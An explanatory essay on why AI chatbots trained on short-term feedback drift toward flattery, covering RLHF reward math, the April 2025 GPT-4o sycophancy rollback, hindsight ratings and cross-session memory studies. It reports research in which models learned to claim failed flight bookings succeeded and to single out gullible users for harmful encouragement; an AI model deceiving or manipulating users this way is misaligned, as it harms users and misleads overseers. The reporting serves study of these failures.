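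*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for estimating a treatment's long-term effect from early signals. First, no hidden factor may affect both which treatment users receive and their outcomes. Random assignment satisfies this condition. Second, the signals must predict outcomes in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment. Third, once the early signals are known, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction. This last condition, called *surrogacy*, is usually the hardest to meet, because the treatment's entire long-term effect must show up in the early signals.

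The example meets all three conditions if the signal is whether a user trusts the chatbot by the second session, but not if it is how much the user liked the session. In old records from a candid chatbot, high scores come from users who trust it and go on to have many more good sessions. A developer would conclude that high scores lead to valuable relationships. She might then switch the chatbot to flattery, which raises a new user's score from 0.6 to 0.8 but prevents trust from forming.

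Statisticians call a result like this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could increase early engagement but reduce the number of people who stay. One cause is a hidden factor that affects both early engagement and whether people stay. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. But getting a busy person to use it more this week won't give her more free time.

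The method can work when the signals are good. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on early signals gave estimates that, after the first month, were indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. Choosing treatments to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted were fairly relaxed about short experiments. Most thought that a change which helps at first rarely turns out to be harmful. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as after two months in 95 per cent of cases. But reversals do happen, and they are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see:

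| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar posts for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

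Microsoft deliberately showed some Bing users worse search results. These users searched more at first because they had to rephrase their queries, but they "gradually lost confidence" and came back less often.

Flattery seems closer to clickbait than to the average change Netflix tests, so the 95 per cent figure is not very reassuring. Two months is also a short time in a relationship. Companies are especially likely to end experiments that look bad early on, so the evidence contains few changes like candour, which would start badly but might end well. All of these outcomes measure use rather than trust, and people can keep using a service they don't trust.

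Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, although a few such experiments may be enough to check whether a set of early signals is reliable. Studying old records without an experiment is riskier. When researchers compared methods of this kind with a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, the methods' estimates were often wrong and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

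### Why a million users can't replace a year

More users make an estimate less noisy. If session scores have a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of 100 flattered and 100 candid sessions has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily miss the true difference of 0.2. With a million of each, the standard error is 0.0014. The developer would know almost exactly how much flattery raises scores in a first session, but would have learned nothing about trust, because none of the sessions lasted long enough to show it.

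A single day's records include some people who have used the chatbot for a year. Two consecutive days could therefore provide pairs of sessions from every stage of a relationship, and a developer could join these into a full year, subject to all the problems above. But this works only for behaviour the chatbot has had for at least a year. If a chatbot becomes candid today, nobody has a year's experience of its candour. The developer has to wait, or assume that the chatbot's users will respond as other people did to something similar.

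Ajeya Cotra, whom AXRP (2021) interviewed when she was a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, included a delay of this kind in her 2020 forecast of when AI might transform society. What she called the *horizon length* is roughly how much experience a model must go through before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. She measured it in seconds of thinking at human speed, and estimated the computation needed for training by multiplying three quantities:

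computation = (computation per second of thought) × (horizon length) × (number of samples).

If a model can learn from the result of one ten-minute session, the horizon length is 600 seconds. If it needs the results of twenty such sessions over a year, the horizon is 12,000 seconds, and training takes twenty times as much computation. A large developer might well have enough computing power for that. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow, so computation may be even less of an obstacle than she expected.

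Cotra's measure doesn't include the wait, because it counts the 200 minutes of conversation and leaves out the rest of the year. A million users can supply a million year-long samples at once, but even the first will take a year. Learning also takes more than one round, since a developer has to change the model and see whether the change helped. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year, but a developer gets only one if the lesson takes a year to appear.

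### From short tasks to long ones

None of this would matter much if skill over short periods extended to long ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also makes AI forecasts, predicted something like this in a comment on Steinhardt's forecast. He expected that once a model could work reliably for a day on many kinds of task, it would generalise and very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and years.

Another reader asked where this improvement would come from. He argued that people check on a model after three days mainly because it has lost track of what they want, not because it can't work for longer. A human employee has the same trouble, since her idea of a project drifts from her manager's within a few days unless they talk. This is a serious objection for relationships, because a chatbot can't know through skill alone that a user has changed jobs since they last spoke.

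AI systems have become better at long tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, and later models have scored higher. But METR (2026) warns that this isn't how long a system can work independently, and that AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. A system can also have a time horizon of many hours without having dealt with the same person twice.

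A more direct test is whether practice on short tasks improves performance on longer ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer supplied a number for the next problem. They trained a small language model in several ways, rewarding it only for the final answer. The table shows the percentage of chains it solved.

| Training | One problem | Two | Five | Six |
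|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Chains growing from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

A model that solved 82.8 per cent of single problems solved only 35 per cent of chains of two, though it would have solved about 69 per cent if its mistakes on each problem were independent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that keeping track of earlier results is a separate skill, which practice on single problems barely improved. Training only on the longest chains didn't work either, for the reason Barak and Edelman gave: the model almost never earned a reward. Training on chains that gradually became longer did help, with a small gain even on chains of six, which the model had never seen in training. It also improved the model's results on some quite different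 tasks, such as logic puzzles.

Other recent work is similarly mixed. *KLong* (2026) trained a model for extremely long tasks and reports that the model also improved on other coding work. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) lengthened its training tasks in stages and found that its models did well in the kinds of setting they had trained in. However, it describes adapting to unfamiliar settings as a key challenge. So there is some evidence that skill learned on shorter tasks can carry over to longer ones, especially when training includes tasks of intermediate length. None of these studies tested whether it carries over to relationships.

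Motwani and colleagues could build long chains from short problems because they knew the rule that connected them. A developer who wants to join short conversations into a simulated year is still trying to find out the rule, such as how much an unwelcome answer on Monday affects whether someone asks for advice on Friday. If she joins conversations with different people and makes up the rule herself, the model will learn her guess. To learn the real rule, it needs at least some records of the same person on both days.

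## What AI training rewards in a conversation

Language models don't learn about relationships from brief conversations alone. Before they talk with users, they train on novels, memoirs, long forum threads and published letters, which can follow the same two people for forty years. Developers then train them further on people's reactions to their replies, and most of those reactions come within minutes.

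| Source of learning | What goes in | What earns a better score | How far ahead the score reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Books, letters, websites | Predicting the next token | One token |
| Ratings of replies | A prompt and some possible replies | The reply a rater prefers | The end of the reply |
| Ratings of conversations | Several turns | The turn or conversation a rater prefers | The end of the conversation |
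| Follow-up messages | A reply and what the user wrote next | Wording that fits what the user turned out to want | One message |
| Engagement | Records of use | Replies that keep people talking or bring them back | One message to several weeks |
| Hindsight | A conversation and its consequences | Replies that people still approve of afterwards | As far as anyone follows the consequences |

### What reading about relationships can teach

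In *pretraining*, a model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The score depends on one token at a time, but the text before that token may run to hundreds of pages. Suppose a man borrows money from a friend in 1911 and never repays it, and the friend refuses him a second loan in a 1919 letter. A model will predict the refusal better if it has linked it to the first loan. Learning to predict one token at a time can therefore teach a model how one event affects another eight years later, as long as the text it processes at once includes both events.

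This is a kind of serial experience, although it is other people's. A model can learn from it how people apologise, which betrayals they tend to forgive, and how they write to an old friend. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, used literature such as novels for extra training because ordinary conversations led to bland replies. The paper gives no figures for this, and the company wanted captivating replies, which are not the same as good relationships.

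Written records are also an unrepresentative sample of relationships. Couples write letters while they live apart and stop when they move in together, so there is often less of a record as the relationship grows closer. Novelists have little reason to write about two colleagues who keep their word to each other for twenty years, and in fiction a confession leads to forgiveness because the author chose that outcome. A model that only reads can't test how someone would have responded to different words, so it may have trouble telling what caused a quarrel from what merely came before it. Very little of this writing describes how people come to trust an AI system over many years, because until recently nobody had the chance to.

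Pretraining also gives a model no reason to behave like a good friend, because it rewards predicting a flatterer's letters as much as predicting a candid friend's. How the model treats users depends heavily, though perhaps not entirely, on later training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) noted in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it was unclear how much of chatbots' tendency to flatter came from later training and how much was already in the pretraining text.

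### How a slight preference becomes a habit

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that after pretraining, the company trains its models to imitate good replies written by people or other models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

One common signal comes from people who compare two replies and pick the better one, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. If reply A scores *d* more than reply B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

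1/(1 + *e*^−*d*).

Suppose raters prefer a flattering reply to a candid one 55 per cent of the time. The two replies' scores then differ by only *d* = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training pushes the model towards higher scores, restrained mainly by a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by *e*^(*d*/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold. A model that used to flatter half the time would flatter 88 per cent of the time, even though raters preferred the candid reply in 45 per cent of comparisons.

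Raters also judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. A rater can check the answer to a sum, but if the question was how to approach an estranged brother, she can only guess how well the advice would work, and her guess becomes the reward.

### Ratings over several turns

A developer can instead ask people to rate longer stretches of conversation. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 human preference judgements about conversations that mix text and pictures. For example, a user might ask for a drawing of a vase and then ask for the vase to be moved. Raters judged single turns on four qualities, such as how well the text was written, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant kept track of earlier turns.

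Chen and colleagues then trained models to predict these judgements. Learning from single turns worked better than learning directly from judgements of whole conversations, perhaps because one judgement of eight turns doesn't show which turns influenced it. Models trained on the opening turns could also predict what raters would prefer later. Training on more turns improved their predictions, but the benefit shrank as the conversation went on. What people want at the start of a conversation therefore helps predict what they want later, but less reliably as the conversation continues, even over a handful of turns.

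AI programs wrote both sides of these conversations and outsiders rated them, so the data doesn't show how real users would react, such as by losing patience with the assistant or coming back the next day to complain. The method may also be hard to extend to much longer records, which take people a long time to read. When five advanced AI models tried to pick the conversation or turn that human raters had preferred, none averaged above 55 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

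### Learning from what users say next

Most users never rate a reply, but many write back. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the user's next message as a training signal. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that she wanted only a yes or no.

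The method adds her complaint to the original prompt, as a hint about what the user will say later. The same model then calculates again how likely it would have been to write each token of its first reply. The learning signal for each token is

ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

In a hypothetical example, the probability of the word "water" falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The signal is ln(1/6), or about −1.8, so training makes that word less likely in similar situations. The probability of "yes" hardly changes, so training has little effect on it. The method needs no rater or separate reward model, because a model can usually work out from a complaint what it should have written.

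Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on 14,000 real conversations from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, then repeated the test with 14,000 unfiltered ones. The table shows scores for a model with eight billion weights.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Unfiltered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality of replies | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
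| Mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

So a model can learn something useful from short, unlabelled conversations. The gains are mostly small, and none of these tests measures trust or anything else that develops between sessions.

The method also works only when the user sends a follow-up message. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out 6,000 of about 20,000 filtered conversations because they ended after the first reply. Some of those users had presumably got what they wanted, while others had given up. When the next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero but sometimes slightly positive, so a bad answer may be slightly rewarded if the user moves on without complaining. Users can also be as grateful for flattery as for good advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that learning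 from users' messages could reward misleading replies, and that the method can't by itself separate good lessons from bad ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

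OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

A modest change in rewards could have a large effect on how often a model flatters. Suppose users' ratings add 0.2 to the score of a flattering reply and the main signal subtracts 0.3, so a candid reply scores 0.1 higher. If the main signal's weight is halved, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher instead. With β at 0.1, a model that began by flattering half the time would end up doing so 27 per cent of the time with the original weight and 62 per cent with the halved weight.

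OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future. The trial had the same weakness as the comparison of flattery and candour over a few sessions, in which flattery comes out ahead. But some testers had sensed this fault before the release, and OpenAI recognised it within two days afterwards, so it did not take months to appear.

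### A model that learned whom to deceive

About five months earlier, experiments with simulated users had produced much worse behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models that played the users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users gave bad ratings when they were told about the error, so the model learned to say that it had booked the flight. The model was rewarded before a real traveller would have discovered that there was no booking.

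Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained then stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and a few gullible users rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving the rest sensible advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Telling different kinds of people apart is an important part of building relationships. The model learned to do this from single exchanges and used it to do harm. Paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the person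 who will rate it.

These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it happens with real users. They also cast doubt on the idea that taking a longer view is enough to make a model behave well. When Williams and colleagues extended the training to as many as ten steps, it became unstable and the models behaved no worse than before. But they expect better training methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective if the reward is still the user's approval.

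### Flattery and misplaced trust

Real users reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot to people who used a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because its replies were less likely to mention the other person. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

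The experiments involved 2,405 people, and a single conversation was enough to shift their views, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous*. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* adds that people thought the two kinds of chatbot equally objective. They trusted the sycophantic one more without noticing that it was one-sided, so their trust was less well calibrated. A developer who trained on these people's ratings, on their reported trust or on their wish to return would have taught the model to flatter. Ordinary models already lean that way. Human judges endorsed about 40 per cent of the actions people described, while most models endorsed more than 80 per cent, according to The News International's *Are sycophantic AI chatbots making people less kind?*

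Asking for the same rating repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed participants for three weeks. Sycophantic conversations consistently made people feel good at the time, but didn't make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. Support from other people usually brings both benefits. Satisfaction ratings collected after every session would have stayed high even though these benefits were missing.

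Some users eventually stop believing the praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 1.29 per cent described a loss of trust, because a chatbot that approves of everything gives no useful feedback. This is a share of discussions, not users, so it doesn't show how common the experience is. By the time a user loses trust, any thumbs-up she gave earlier may already have shaped the model.

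### Whether users come back

It takes longer to observe whether a user returns than to collect a rating. To see how returning relates to shorter-term signals, Irvine and colleagues trained a small reward model on records from Chai's app to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, accept it without asking for another version, or both. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same. Chai then followed separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

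| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that lengthened conversations the most were the least effective at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that people disliked was about twice as effective, though it barely lengthened conversations. A developer who chose a reward based on conversation length would therefore have chosen the wrong one, even for commercial purposes.

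Chai measured retention but didn't train on it directly. Doing so would take a month for each version of the chatbot, and the developer would still have to work out which messages had brought a user back.

Whether users return has one advantage over a rating as a measure, because by then they have had time to discover some of the consequences of the conversation. A traveller whose booking assistant left them without a seat on the plane probably won't use it again. But people also return out of habit or because they have no alternative, and they can't hold a mistake against a chatbot if they never discover it.

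A chatbot that makes more mistakes can keep a user longer if she notices fewer of them. Suppose a user leaves for good the first time she notices a mistake. One chatbot is wrong in 10 per cent of sessions and says when it is unsure, so she notices every mistake and stays for ten sessions on average. Another is wrong in 20 per cent of sessions but sounds so confident that she notices only a quarter of its mistakes, so her chance of leaving after each session is 5 per cent and she stays for twenty sessions on average.

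If *e* is the share of sessions with a mistake and *n* is the share of mistakes that a user notices, she will first notice one after an average of 1/(*en*) sessions. Training on retention rewards a model for lowering either number, and it may be easier to make mistakes sound right than to make fewer of them. Measuring retention over a longer period doesn't help with mistakes that users never notice.

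### Rating advice after its consequences

One proposed remedy is to ask users for a rating only after they have learned how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had a table of prices and features for three products, and the customer could learn about them only by asking. The researchers trained some models on ratings that customers gave at the end of the conversation, and others on ratings that customers gave after choosing whether to buy and finding out whether the product met their needs. During training, AI models played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

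Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1. A product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. When models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but real value fell below zero, so the customers would have done better to buy nothing. One such model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three televisions had that resolution, while a model trained with hindsight correctly told her that none did.

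Someone who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will work out, and the chatbot can influence her prediction. Once she has seen the outcome, the chatbot can't persuade her that it was different. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate, as long as nothing the chatbot tells the customer can affect how the simulator judges a product.

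They also tested the finished models on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost equally before they knew the outcome, but very differently once they knew it. A customer survey at the end of the chat would have missed this difference.

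This is good evidence that a better-timed rating can remove an incentive to mislead, but a purchase is much simpler than a friendship. The customer had one requirement and soon learned whether the product met it. People who bought nothing got no further information, so their later ratings might not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. To simulate the consequences of candour over a year, a developer would need to know how people respond to it over that period. Liang and colleagues accept that long, complicated situations will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

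### What psychotherapists learn from their clients

Psychotherapists are perhaps the closest human comparison. A therapist may see hundreds of clients, many for only a few sessions, and much of her work depends on building a good relationship with each one. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?*, Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016) studied 170 therapists and their 6,591 clients. The records covered nearly five years per therapist on average, and almost eighteen for one. Before and after treatment, clients answered a 45-item questionnaire about how they were doing, and the researchers checked whether each therapist's later clients improved more than her earlier ones.

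Clients improved slightly less as their therapists gained experience, though some therapists did get better. The decline was about a hundredth of a standard deviation a year, and it appeared whether the researchers measured experience in years or in clients. Later clients might have been harder to treat, but the decline remained after the researchers allowed for several differences between clients and caseloads. The therapists were about as effective overall as those in clinical trials, so they may have had less room to improve than beginners would.

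Over the same period, clients became less likely to drop out early, so the therapists apparently got better at keeping clients but not at helping them. A company that trained a chatbot on retention would have counted the lower dropout rate as an improvement.

Feedback on outcomes may help, but access to it doesn't seem to be enough, since therapists in this study already had access to their clients' scores. A second 2016 study by Goldberg and others, *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, examined an agency whose therapists also discussed their results with consultants and practised deliberately. Over seven years, with 153 therapists and 5,128 clients, therapists' results improved by about 0.034 standard deviations a year. At that rate, a therapist would improve by about a third of a standard deviation in ten years. The study had no comparison agency, so something other than the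 feedback may have caused the improvement.

A therapist can ignore feedback scores, but training changes a model's weights in response to whatever reward it receives. Good feedback is therefore more likely to improve an AI system than a therapist, but bad feedback is also more likely to make it worse. A therapist who notices that clients like praise can still decide that they need something else, whereas a model will do this only if earlier training or another part of the reward teaches it to.

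### Brevity or the wrong reward

Many of the failures described here could be detected when they happened. The booking tool had reported an error, the table of products showed that no television had 8K resolution, and OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o after talking with it. These failures arose because training rewarded what users liked at the time. Preventing them did not require longer conversations, because a grader with access to the same facts could have penalised each reply immediately.

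A model cannot learn other lessons from a short conversation, however carefully someone grades it. A grader can confirm that a criticism was accurate and kindly worded, but she cannot tell whether it will make the user more willing to raise a serious problem next month, whether a user will still accept an apology after a second mistake, or whether a satisfied user will gradually stop checking the answers. Letters and novels describe many such cases between people, and a model may be able to form a reasonable first guess from them. To find out whether that guess is right for people using an AI system, a developer needs later sessions with the same users.

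Training on longer interactions can't make up for a bad reward, as the example of the overconfident chatbot shows, but a better reward helps even without them. If keeping promises and admitting mistakes early work about as well over ten years as any cleverer policy, a model could learn much of what trust requires by being rewarded for honesty in single conversations. It would still need training across several sessions to learn when a particular user is ready for a blunter answer.

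## How an AI system adapts to one person across sessions

An AI system could keep the general skill of getting to know someone in its weights, and what it learns about one person in its cross-session memory. If it lost that memory, it would be like a tutor who loses her notebook and has to get to know her pupils again, but still knows how to teach.

### Practising on one user after another

A developer could train the general skill as follows.

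1. Pick a user and start with an empty memory.
2. Run a session in which the model can read the memory.
3. Let the model update the memory, then run the next session with the same user, and so on for perhaps twenty sessions.
4. Score the sessions and adjust the weights to make the choices that led to a high total more likely.
5. Clear the memory and repeat with another user.
6. After training, freeze the weights and test the model on users it has never met.

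If session *i* earns a score of *r*ᵢ and each user has *K* sessions, training maximises the average over users of

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_K.

What the model writes in its memory after session *i* can affect only later sessions, so the reward for writing it is *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_K.

As with flattery and candour, the best choice depends on how many sessions count toward the score. Suppose that asking a new user about her work lowers the first session's score by 0.2 points, because she wanted an answer, but raises every later session's score by 0.05 points. Asking raises the total score only when there are more than five sessions, so a model trained on runs of three sessions would learn not to ask.

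The memory starts empty with each user, so the model's weights have to encode habits that work with people in general. Because a model might still memorise users it encountered repeatedly in training, it has to be tested on new ones. Twenty sessions with a real person could take months, so researchers have started with language models that play the users.

### Twenty sessions with a simulated user

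In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) built a test that includes most of these steps. Each simulated user has a problem that the AI assistant can't see, an invented personality and three preferences about how the assistant should behave. One user might want no pleasantries, at most three sentences per reply and a confidence estimate with every answer. The user keeps a draft solution and improves it only when a reply is helpful and follows the preferences. Otherwise the user complains. A session ends when the user is satisfied or after ten turns.

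The test has 100 users and five sets of problems, two in mathematics and one each in logic, medicine and general knowledge. Each user works through 20 problems from each set, one per session, which makes 10,000 sessions for every assistant tested. After each session, the assistant updates a short set of notes about the user's preferences, then reads the notes at the start of the next session.

Mehri and colleagues also trained two small models to write better notes, using 100 other users and other problems. For each conversation, the model being trained wrote several versions of its notes. Another model scored them on how fully they covered the user's complaints without inventing any, and training made high-scoring notes more likely. The table shows how often users reached the right answer and how many times per session they complained.

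| Model | Success without memory | With notes | With trained notes | Complaints without memory | With notes | With trained notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | – | 3.00 | 2.65 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | – | 2.98 | 1.96 | – |

Qwen did slightly worse with notes it wrote before being trained in note-taking than with no memory, but after that training it did better than in either case. Training can therefore put the skill of taking useful notes about a person into the weights, and here the skill carried over to new users. This is direct evidence that the division of labour can work, at least for preferences.

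The new users in the test were probably similar to the training users, however. Their preferences came from a list of about twenty, so each user most likely had a new combination of familiar preferences. A real user may want something that nobody in the training data wanted. Training also scored the notes rather than the sessions that followed, so it could not teach a model to ask a question in one session to help in a later one. The models tended to get worse at other tasks, such as writing replies, until Mehri and colleagues adjusted the training to prevent this.

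Most of the drop in complaints came in the first five sessions, and the number levelled off towards the last ten. One would expect this if there are only three things to learn about each person.

### Knowing what someone wants and doing it

Mehri and colleagues also ran Llama 3.3 70B under easier and harder conditions. Averaged over the five sets of problems, its success rates were:

| Condition | Success |
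|---|---|
| The model solves the problem alone | 66.7% |
| It helps a user who has no preferences | 62.3% |
| It helps a user with preferences, without memory | 41.8% |
| It knows the preferences from the start | 46.3% |
| It learns the preferences and keeps notes | 46.4% |

The preferences lowered success by about 20 points, and notes recovered fewer than five of those points. Telling the model the preferences in advance helped no more than the notes did. The notes may have made up for the slow start by recording details that the official descriptions left out, such as when a preference applied and what had satisfied the user before.

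In this test, the main difficulty was solving a hard problem while doing what the user wanted, rather than finding out what that was. A new colleague may be in the same position when she knows that her manager likes one-page reports but can't fit the argument on one page. As Mehri and colleagues acknowledge, real people can learn something from a reply in the wrong format. The simulated users refused to, so the test exaggerates the difficulty.

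### Nineteen real users

Mehri and colleagues then tried the notes with 19 volunteers from their university, who had backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each volunteer completed four series of three sessions, some series with memory and some without. Each series covered either coding alone or a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The researchers assigned the preferences, though volunteers could add their own.

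By the third session, conversations about coding averaged 6.3 messages with memory and 10.1 without. In the mixed series, the averages were 4.7 and 7.1. After each session, the volunteers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the assistant would keep improving and remember what they liked.

| Confidence | After session 1 | After session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 2.74 | 3.74 |
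| Coding, without memory | 3.05 | 1.53 |
| Mixed, with memory | 3.00 | 4.21 |
| Mixed, without memory | 2.74 | 1.37 |

Forgetting lowered confidence more than remembering raised it. Both changes were justified, since one assistant did remember and the other didn't, so people can develop fairly well-calibrated trust in an assistant's memory within three sessions. But trust in memory is narrow, and volunteers could see directly whether it was deserved. All twelve sessions also took place within about an hour and a half, so the study could not test what happens when someone comes back after a bad week.

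Volunteers said the assistant with memory seemed more personal and handled vague requests better. But it was less good at applying what it had learned in one kind of task to another, and its notes worked less well than stating a preference again.

### Learning from "thanks" and "redo"

A system can also adapt to a person without changing its weights. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) gave each user two vectors, or lists of numbers, that influence which stored preferences the assistant sees. One vector carries over between sessions, and the other resets to zero each session to capture what the user currently wants.

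When a user writes a message, the system searches its stored preferences, such as "show each step when solving algebra". It gives each one a score,

score = relevance to the message + match with the user's vectors,

and shows the assistant those with the highest scores. It then looks at the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" count as a small reward and words such as "redo" as a penalty. After a reward, the vectors move towards the preferences the assistant has just used, and after a penalty they move away. Like the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, this one uses follow-up messages instead of ratings.

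Hao and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated users, each with 60 sessions of mathematics or coding and an average of 43 preferences. Llama 3.1 8B served as the assistant. A session timed out if the task was not complete after ten turns.

| What the assistant could use | Success | Sessions that timed out | Tokens the user wrote per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
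| The full history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Every stored preference | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |
| Preferences chosen by relevance alone | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Notes after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| Preferences chosen with the user's vectors | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

Over 60 sessions, even the best method raised success by less than a percentage point over having no memory. Its main benefit was that users didn't have to repeat themselves, so they wrote about 17 per cent less. Compared with notes, it significantly reduced timeouts and the amount users had to write, but the difference in success could easily be due to chance.

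Because each set of vectors belongs to one user, the ten-thousandth user gets no benefit from the others beyond what the designers built in. Training the note-writer does let later users benefit from earlier ones, and a developer could combine the two methods.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

A colleague who wants blunt comments on a draft may not want them on the morning of the presentation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can learn preferences that change with the situation. In one of its examples, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods in a paper with Dr Chen, who has argued with him about newer methods, but wants to emphasise computational methods in a paper with Dr Park, who likes them.

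CUPID contains 756 histories of simulated users. Each history has eight conversations followed by a new request. In the conversations, the user reveals preferences indirectly by objecting to replies, and the model has to work out which preference applies to the new request. Human checkers confirmed that the conversations contained the necessary evidence, and Kim and colleagues corrected about 9 per cent of the histories.

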